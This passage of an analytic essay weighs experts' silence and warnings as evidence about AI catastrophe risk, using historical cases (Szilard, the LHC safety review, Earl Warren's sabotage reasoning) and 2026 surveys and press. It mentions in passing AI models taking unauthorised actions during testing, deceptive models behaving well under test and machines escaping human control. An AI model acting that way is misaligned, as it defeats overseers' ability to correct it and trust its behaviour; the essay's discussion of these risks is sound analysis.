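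Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later recalled thinking about it as he walked, and realizing while crossing a street that if an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs and understood what the idea might lead to.

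Other physicists were unenthusiastic, for decent reasons. Szilard did not know which element would work, and his favourite candidate, beryllium, does not. His patent also relied partly on particles nobody had observed. Scientists did not discover uranium fission, which made the bomb possible, until December 1938.

Rutherford was one of the best people an outsider could have asked about nuclear energy in 1933, yet the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than twelve years later. He knew a great deal about the known ways of releasing nuclear energy, but the bomb relied on one that had not yet been discovered. His denial was weak evidence for much the same reason as Lovelock's statement that CFCs posed no conceivable hazard.

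The historian John Jenkin argues instead that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford recognized the danger but did not disclose it. This theory is hard to confirm because it concerns what Rutherford chose to hide, but it illustrates how a worried expert may deny a danger instead of staying silent.

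In New York in early 1939, Szilard tried to convince Enrico Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. By Szilard's account, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he saw only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. In March, experiments in New York and Paris showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard tried to keep the results secret, but according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, the attempt largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team, refused to cooperate. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* dates fairly complete self-censorship to more than a year later.

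From then on, physicists said nothing about chain reactions because they were worried. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He judged the silence much more likely if there was a bomb project than if there wasn't. He could draw that conclusion only because he knew that physicists had been publishing eagerly before they stopped.

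### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched. The physicists were calm and published their reasons. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had commissioned a safety report in 2003 and then an update, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008).

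Their main argument concerns cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. A cosmic ray with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces a collision at least as energetic as the LHC's. Ellis and colleagues calculated from the measured rate of such rays that more than 3 × 10²² have hit the Earth since it formed. The collider's two main detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in total. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

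Ellis and colleagues discuss a gap in the argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. They reply that such tiny black holes should decay almost at once. If the black holes did not decay, most would be electrically charged, and the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth, would have trapped them, and those stars still exist.

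Four of the five authors worked for CERN. CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* describes a check by five other physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, and CERN says its full scientific policy committee agreed unanimously with their findings. Although that committee was also CERN's own, any physicist could check the safety argument against published data, which nobody could easily do with Kehoe's claims about lead.

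A published argument can still be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in it is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

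An earlier American collider had already run for five years with a safety case that used the Earth's survival as evidence. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning was flawed, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. For the same reason, the Earth's survival since the LHC started running in 2008 is weaker evidence of the collider's safety than it appears.

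The correction that Ord and colleagues propose matters most for tiny probabilities and hardly changes an estimate of 5%, so it makes little difference to the AI surveys. The larger difference between the two cases is that physicists could point to billions of years of natural collisions, while no comparable natural record exists for machines more capable than people.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first volume included no examples of false alarms. Its editors had asked industry for some but received none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and judged whether each was a false alarm.

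| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists have not settled the matter | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics ignored other risks of the same thing | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
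| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three accepted cases were the artificial sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. The swine flu case shows how specialists can sincerely raise a false alarm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American base caught a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so officials set out to vaccinate the whole country. They vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

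Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their figures do not support so strong a conclusion. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The first condition suits a study of regulation, but it excludes the MMR scare, which was a false alarm in the sense that matters here. The second excludes any unresolved case, even if most scientists doubt that there is a danger.

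Counting all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated ones as false alarms would raise the total from 4 to 47, more than half the list. That is surely too many, but it shows how much the total depends on the definition of a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

The sample is a bigger problem, because most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. So 4 in 88 is the share of those critics' complaints that held up. It doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, let alone how often harmless technologies provoke warnings. The list also omits recombinant DNA research, where researchers in the field raised the alarm themselves. To estimate how often practitioners raise false alarms, someone would have to sample harmless technologies and look up what their makers had said about them.

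### Ng's argument from past panics

In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng endorses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that a predictable moral panic has followed every new technology. People once feared that novels would corrupt the young, that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Ng thought the fears about AI in 2023 were similar.

He is right that people often fear harmless things, and this weakens alarms as evidence of danger. In the earlier example, where each of the four links holds with probability 0.9, suppose false alarms occur 5% of the time whether or not a technology is dangerous. Hearing an alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by about 13. If false alarms occur half the time, it multiplies them by only 1.7. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.34 in both cases. So a long history of panics is a reason to take alarms less seriously, but it doesn't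 make silence any more reassuring.

The panics on Ng's list also came largely from people who did not make the technology. They would be more comparable to the fears about AI if lift engineers had been the ones warning about brain fever. Ng noted that the fears about AI were more intense and had support from prominent scientists, and wrote that he felt a responsibility to keep an open mind.

A collection of fears that look silly today has the opposite selection effect to a collection of late lessons, because it leaves out the warnings that proved right. It includes the people who called the car a "devil wagon" but not Yandell Henderson, who warned in 1925 about the harm leaded gasoline would do. Even the fear of cars is a doubtful example of a silly fear, since road crashes now kill more than a million people a year.

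### How far the three hazards resemble AI

Lead, CFCs and resistant bacteria did their damage gradually and left traces that people outside the industry could measure. Lovelock could use a detector to find out where CFCs were, and Patterson could measure lead in snow, without relying on DuPont or the Ethyl Corporation. If an AI catastrophe came suddenly, from a model that only its developer had tested, outsiders might have nothing to measure beforehand. This makes practitioners' silence less reassuring for AI, because nobody else would be able to correct them.

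A false alarm about a future AI system could survive for decades, because no measurement made today would settle it. By contrast, if Molina and Rowland had been wrong about CFCs, the balloon flights of 1975 could have exposed the mistake within a year or so. This difference is a reason to expect more false alarms about AI than about a gas.

Specialists can still notice warning signs before a sudden disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings from the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and the paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. That is fair, but Boisjoly's team had at least seen damaged seals from earlier flights.

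The unauthorised actions that AI models took during testing in 2026 may be a similar kind of evidence. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate of a catastrophic risk against the smaller accidents it predicts. If such accidents come before a catastrophe, practitioners' silence should be stronger evidence that the risk is low.

No historical case can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or only moderately harmful, and he thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw a "black ball", a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about colliders applies here too, so people should be wary of inferring from their own survival that black balls are rare. The historical record is more useful for catastrophes that leave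 survivors, which could include a permanent loss of human control, but it contains no example of that either.

Silence about AI is in one respect more informative than silence about CFCs was before 1974. Researchers described how machines might escape human control decades before anyone could build a capable one, so a practitioner who says nothing today has at least had the chance to hear about the risk.

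## Discounting silence and warnings by the same standard

A person who knows all the ways a warning can fail can explain away any silence. The researchers may not have looked for the hazard, may have looked and missed it, or may fear for their jobs, and any of these can be true. But if someone offers such an explanation whenever researchers are quiet, and also counts every warning as proof of danger, nothing researchers say or leave unsaid could weaken that person's belief in the danger.

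### The saboteurs who did nothing

Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, reasoned this way in February 1942 when he told a congressional committee why he feared sabotage by Japanese Americans. Nobody had reported any in California since the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor eleven weeks earlier, and many people found that reassuring. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, Warren called the absence of reports "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that saboteurs were waiting for a set date. The chairman suggested that they would be fools to reveal themselves early, and Warren agreed.

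Warren interpreted a second silence the same way. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them of disloyalty or subversion, and all said no. He found this almost unbelievable, because German and Italian residents often came forward with information. He did not consider that the Japanese residents might have had nothing to report. If they had reported plots, he would surely have counted that against them too. The government later interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and the wave of sabotage never came.

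Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, compares such reasoning to the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If an accused woman was afraid in prison, her fear proved her guilt. If she was calm, that proved it too, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. Yudkowsky's objection comes from probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up:

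P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability someone assigns to a hypothesis today is the average of the probabilities they might assign tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If seeing a piece of evidence would raise the probability of the hypothesis, not seeing it must lower that probability. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence, and statisticians call it the law of total expectation.

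A warning can raise the probability of danger by much more than silence lowers it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that practitioners warn about 5 of those 100 and about 1 of the 900 safe ones. A warning then raises the probability of danger from 10% to 83%, because 5 of the 6 technologies with warnings are dangerous. Silence lowers it only to 9.6%, because 95 of the other 994 are dangerous. The large rise happens 6 times in 1,000 and the small fall 994 times, so the average probability stays at 10%. Someone can therefore consistently treat a warning as strong evidence of danger and silence as very weak evidence of safety, but can't also treat that silence as a sign of danger.

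Warren was partly right. Suppose he had started with a 5% chance of a disciplined plot, whose members would certainly wait, and a 5% chance of an undisciplined one, whose members had only a 20% chance of doing nothing for eleven weeks. If there was no plot, there would certainly be no sabotage. Eleven weeks without sabotage should then have raised the chance of a disciplined plot from 5% to 5.2%, but lowered the chance of any plot from 10% to about 6.3%, because an undisciplined one had become much less likely. Warren noticed that a disciplined plot would explain the quiet but overlooked that having no plot would explain it equally well.

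Silence can still be a bad sign. A finance minister who dodges a direct question about the national debt makes listeners more suspicious, but only because plainly denying a problem would have reassured them. To defend his reasoning the same way, Warren would have had to say that a few acts of sabotage would have reassured him.

### What the worried have to give up

In the AI version of the disciplined plot, everyone in the field sees the danger and employers have silenced them all. Silence is evidence for that story over one in which AI is dangerous and staff speak freely. But silence still lowers the probability that AI is dangerous, unless the silencing is so complete that nobody would ever have spoken.

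Suppose that in August 2026 someone put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thought there was a 20% chance that senior staff at AI companies would soon say in public that AI could kill everyone. In September several did, and she raised her estimate to 30%. To be consistent, she must have been prepared to lower it to 5% if none had. If she would have stayed at 10% in that case, she had no reason to raise her estimate after the warnings.

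The same arithmetic limits how much anyone can learn from a warning they expected. If she had been 90% sure the warnings were coming, they could have raised her estimate to 11.1% at most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei had been issuing similar warnings for years, so another one from him was weak evidence. Jacob Coxon's resignation was more surprising, but AI companies have thousands of employees, so it was fairly likely that one of them would eventually leave and say such a thing. The huge audience for his posts isn't evidence either way about whether he was right.

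The same standard applies to tests of AI models. Many people became more worried when models took unauthorised actions during testing in the summer of 2026. They should become at least slightly less worried when a model behaves well. The change can reasonably be small, since a deceptive model might also behave well under test, but they cannot count good behaviour as proof of deception.

### Warnings as advertising

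Sceptics can make Warren's mistake in reverse. Many of them argued in 2015 that there was little to fear because the people building AI were calm. When builders began to warn of the danger, some critics replied that talk of extinction is good for business. If someone makes both arguments about the same people, neither silence nor warnings from those people could change that person's belief that AI is safe.

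But the business argument deserves to be taken seriously. Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking enormous investments need to sell an enormously powerful technology, and few things sound more powerful than a threat to the species. He allows that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can also serve as advertising, "intentional or not".

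Other writers suspect a commercial motive. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads insiders' warnings as claims that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks that even stories of AI agents escaping win press coverage and impress investors. The motive could also be political. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American tobacco executives met in 1953 and chose to answer the evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. Vice had complained in 2023 that the extinction statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

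Suppose the critics are largely right, and a chief executive would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. Her warning should raise a 10% estimate of the risk to only about 14%, but her silence should lower it to 2.7%, because she would be passing up free advertising. A company's silence is more reassuring the more it would profit from a warning. A critic who thinks executives would warn equally often in either case has to ignore both their warnings and their silence.

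The profit motive may explain some of the warnings, but it cannot explain where the idea came from. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concern dates back decades, long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that calling it a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false". He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about timing. Its writers recall advising Sam Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI because it would probably increase the danger. This answers only the claim that AI companies invented the fear, since they can still exploit an old one.

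Altman's record is awkward for both sides. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When he addressed Congress in 2023, according to the same page, he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns but not that one. Since Congress was one of his largest audiences, the omission is some evidence that his extinction warnings aren't a sales pitch. But he might well pitch investors differently from people who could regulate him.

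Warnings have also had downsides for the people and companies giving them. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, as Fortune (2026) reports, so he had no investment left to promote. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the companies took the warnings as a safety alarm. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* portrays founders as seemingly baffled that the public believed them. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings in October, as Serazio notes, so the companies still had much to gain from impressing investors. The downsides are therefore better evidence of sincerity for Coxon than for Anthropic.

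If commercial interest were producing the fear, people in industry should name existential risk more often in surveys than people in universities. Karanam notes that the 3% share in O'Donovan's survey was about the same in both groups. This is weak evidence about chief executives, but it counts against the idea that worry in the wider field is a by-product of selling AI.

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering* concludes that motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave, and that readers should study the arguments instead. The first claim is true, but most people rely on testimony because they cannot assess the machines themselves, so a witness's motives matter a good deal to them. A reasonable listener would discount executives heavily and employees who hold shares somewhat less. She would have little commercial reason to discount an academic who answered an anonymous survey.

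### Who joins the field and who leaves

Even honest answers can mislead if people's fears affect which jobs they take. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates, 300 of whom fear AI. Suppose 40% of the others go to work on building AI, but only 20% of the fearful do, because they would rather not help. Of the resulting 340 builders, 60 (18%) are afraid. If 30 of the fearful and 7 of the others take jobs in AI safety, 81% of that group are afraid. The difference between the two groups comes entirely from who chose which job, since nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

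People also leave. Fortune (2026) lists some who left before Coxon: Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024, and the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026. When a worried person leaves, the remaining staff are a little less worried on average. Leike then joined Anthropic, and moves like his concentrate worried people in the companies they consider most careful. Some of the alarm among Anthropic's staff in 2026 may therefore reflect whom the company attracted, as well as what they saw there.

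Builders and safety specialists differ greatly. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public.

| | Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 |
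|---|---|---|
| Who answered | People who had published at leading AI venues | People at a summit on existential risk |
| Cause they considered | AI | Any cause |
| Number of answers | 1,321 | 59 |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 34% |

The lowest answer among the 59 leaders was 5%, the same as the researchers' median. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more.

Part of the gap comes from the questions, which allowed the leaders but not the researchers to include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their estimates. The leaders also disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, which might not make the future bad. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time.

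Selection must account for much of the rest. Hardly anyone who puts the risk at one in a million would spend a career on it, and the organisers cautioned that the group probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. The builders are no more neutral, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone is unlikely to enjoy making it more capable. Publication lists at AI conferences therefore under-represent such people.

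The leaders' answer still has some value, because they have spent far longer on the question than most builders, and some presumably became worried because they studied it. But if study were the main cause of the gap, researchers who had thought hard about the subject should have given answers much closer to 25% than their colleagues did. AI Impacts found that their answers were only slightly higher. Averaging the two medians would not help, since the result would depend on how many people of each kind were asked.

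A person's view is more informative when their position makes it unlikely. Selection alone would lead us to expect roughly what we see when a safety specialist is worried or a builder is calm. Hinton's alarm after a career building neural networks is stronger evidence, as would be a leading safety researcher's announcement that the danger was small. Even these cases can mislead, because journalists seek out converts and ignore the many people who never change their minds.

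### Following the field or weighing the arguments

Few laypeople can settle the question alone, so they have to decide how far to follow the people who study it. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) defends epistemic modesty, the principle that people's confidence in a belief should reflect the evidence that they are prone to error. He uses Adam Elga's example of someone short of oxygen who feels clear-headed while making mistakes in a calculation. Once that person learns how thin the air is, they should trust their answer less, even if they can find nothing wrong with it.

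Disagreement among experts has a similar effect. Christensen imagines a student who is 95% confident of her answer to a philosophical puzzle. She then learns that a little over 70% of specialists agree with her and over 20% favour the opposite answer, and her confidence drops to about 75%.

Modesty rules out extreme estimates of AI risk. A reader who puts the risk at one in a million needs to explain how she avoided an error that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than half the researchers in the 2023 survey made. A reader who is 99% sure of extinction needs to explain why she is right and Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the researchers who gave less than 5% are wrong. But modesty doesn't support the argument from silence, because nobody can defer to an opinion that the experts haven't expressed. Where a survey has recorded their opinions, it is a better guide than their silence.

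Philosophers have objected that modesty undermines itself, because they disagree about whether it is correct, and by its own standard nobody should then be very confident in it. Christensen accepts this but argues that a person can rationally keep following modesty while doubting that it is the right policy. A layperson doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle the question, since the oxygen example is persuasive without a complete theory of rational belief.

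*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from the same website as the reply about fear-mongering, makes a criticism that matters more here. It advises readers to judge the two sides' arguments for themselves and to treat the reasons for the disagreement as an afterthought. It argues that such a deep split is a sign of an immature field. Immature fields are usually safe, it says, because people who don't yet understand something can't make it dangerous. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not build a nuclear bomb. It considers AI different because developers grow their systems by training and can make them more powerful without understanding them.

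The point about training is good, because it means that poor understanding does not stop progress. The history is less convincing. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard still disagreed about whether a chain reaction was likely in early 1939, six years before Hiroshima. Conservation of expected evidence also limits what anyone can infer from the split among experts. If division is a bad sign, some other state of the field must be a better one, and that would be unanimous calm rather than unanimous alarm. Division should therefore worry mainly those who had expected the experts to be calm.

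When experts defer to one another, their public estimates can become harder to interpret. Suppose three researchers privately put the risk at 20%, 2% and 2%, an average of 8%. The most worried speaks first and says 20%. The second averages that with her own view and says 11%. The third averages both statements with his own view and also says 11%. Their public estimates average 14%. If the private views are instead 2%, 20% and 20%, and the least worried researcher speaks first, the same procedure produces a public average of 8%, although the private average is 14%. Researchers would help their listeners by giving both the estimate they reached alone and the one they hold after listening to colleagues.

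How far a layperson should defer to experts depends on the question. People who test AI models find out fairly quickly when they are wrong about what a model can do, so she should usually trust their account over her own impression. Experts who predict that a future system will or will not escape human control get no such correction. They also disagree with each other, and much of the question lies outside their training. She has more reason to examine the arguments about control herself, though she is at least as fallible as the experts.

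She can make the task manageable by looking for the point where the two sides start to disagree. One such point is whether developers will be able to tell when a capable system is deceiving them. New results on that question will keep arriving, and if she writes down beforehand which ones would raise her estimate and which would lower it, she will find it harder to do what Warren did.
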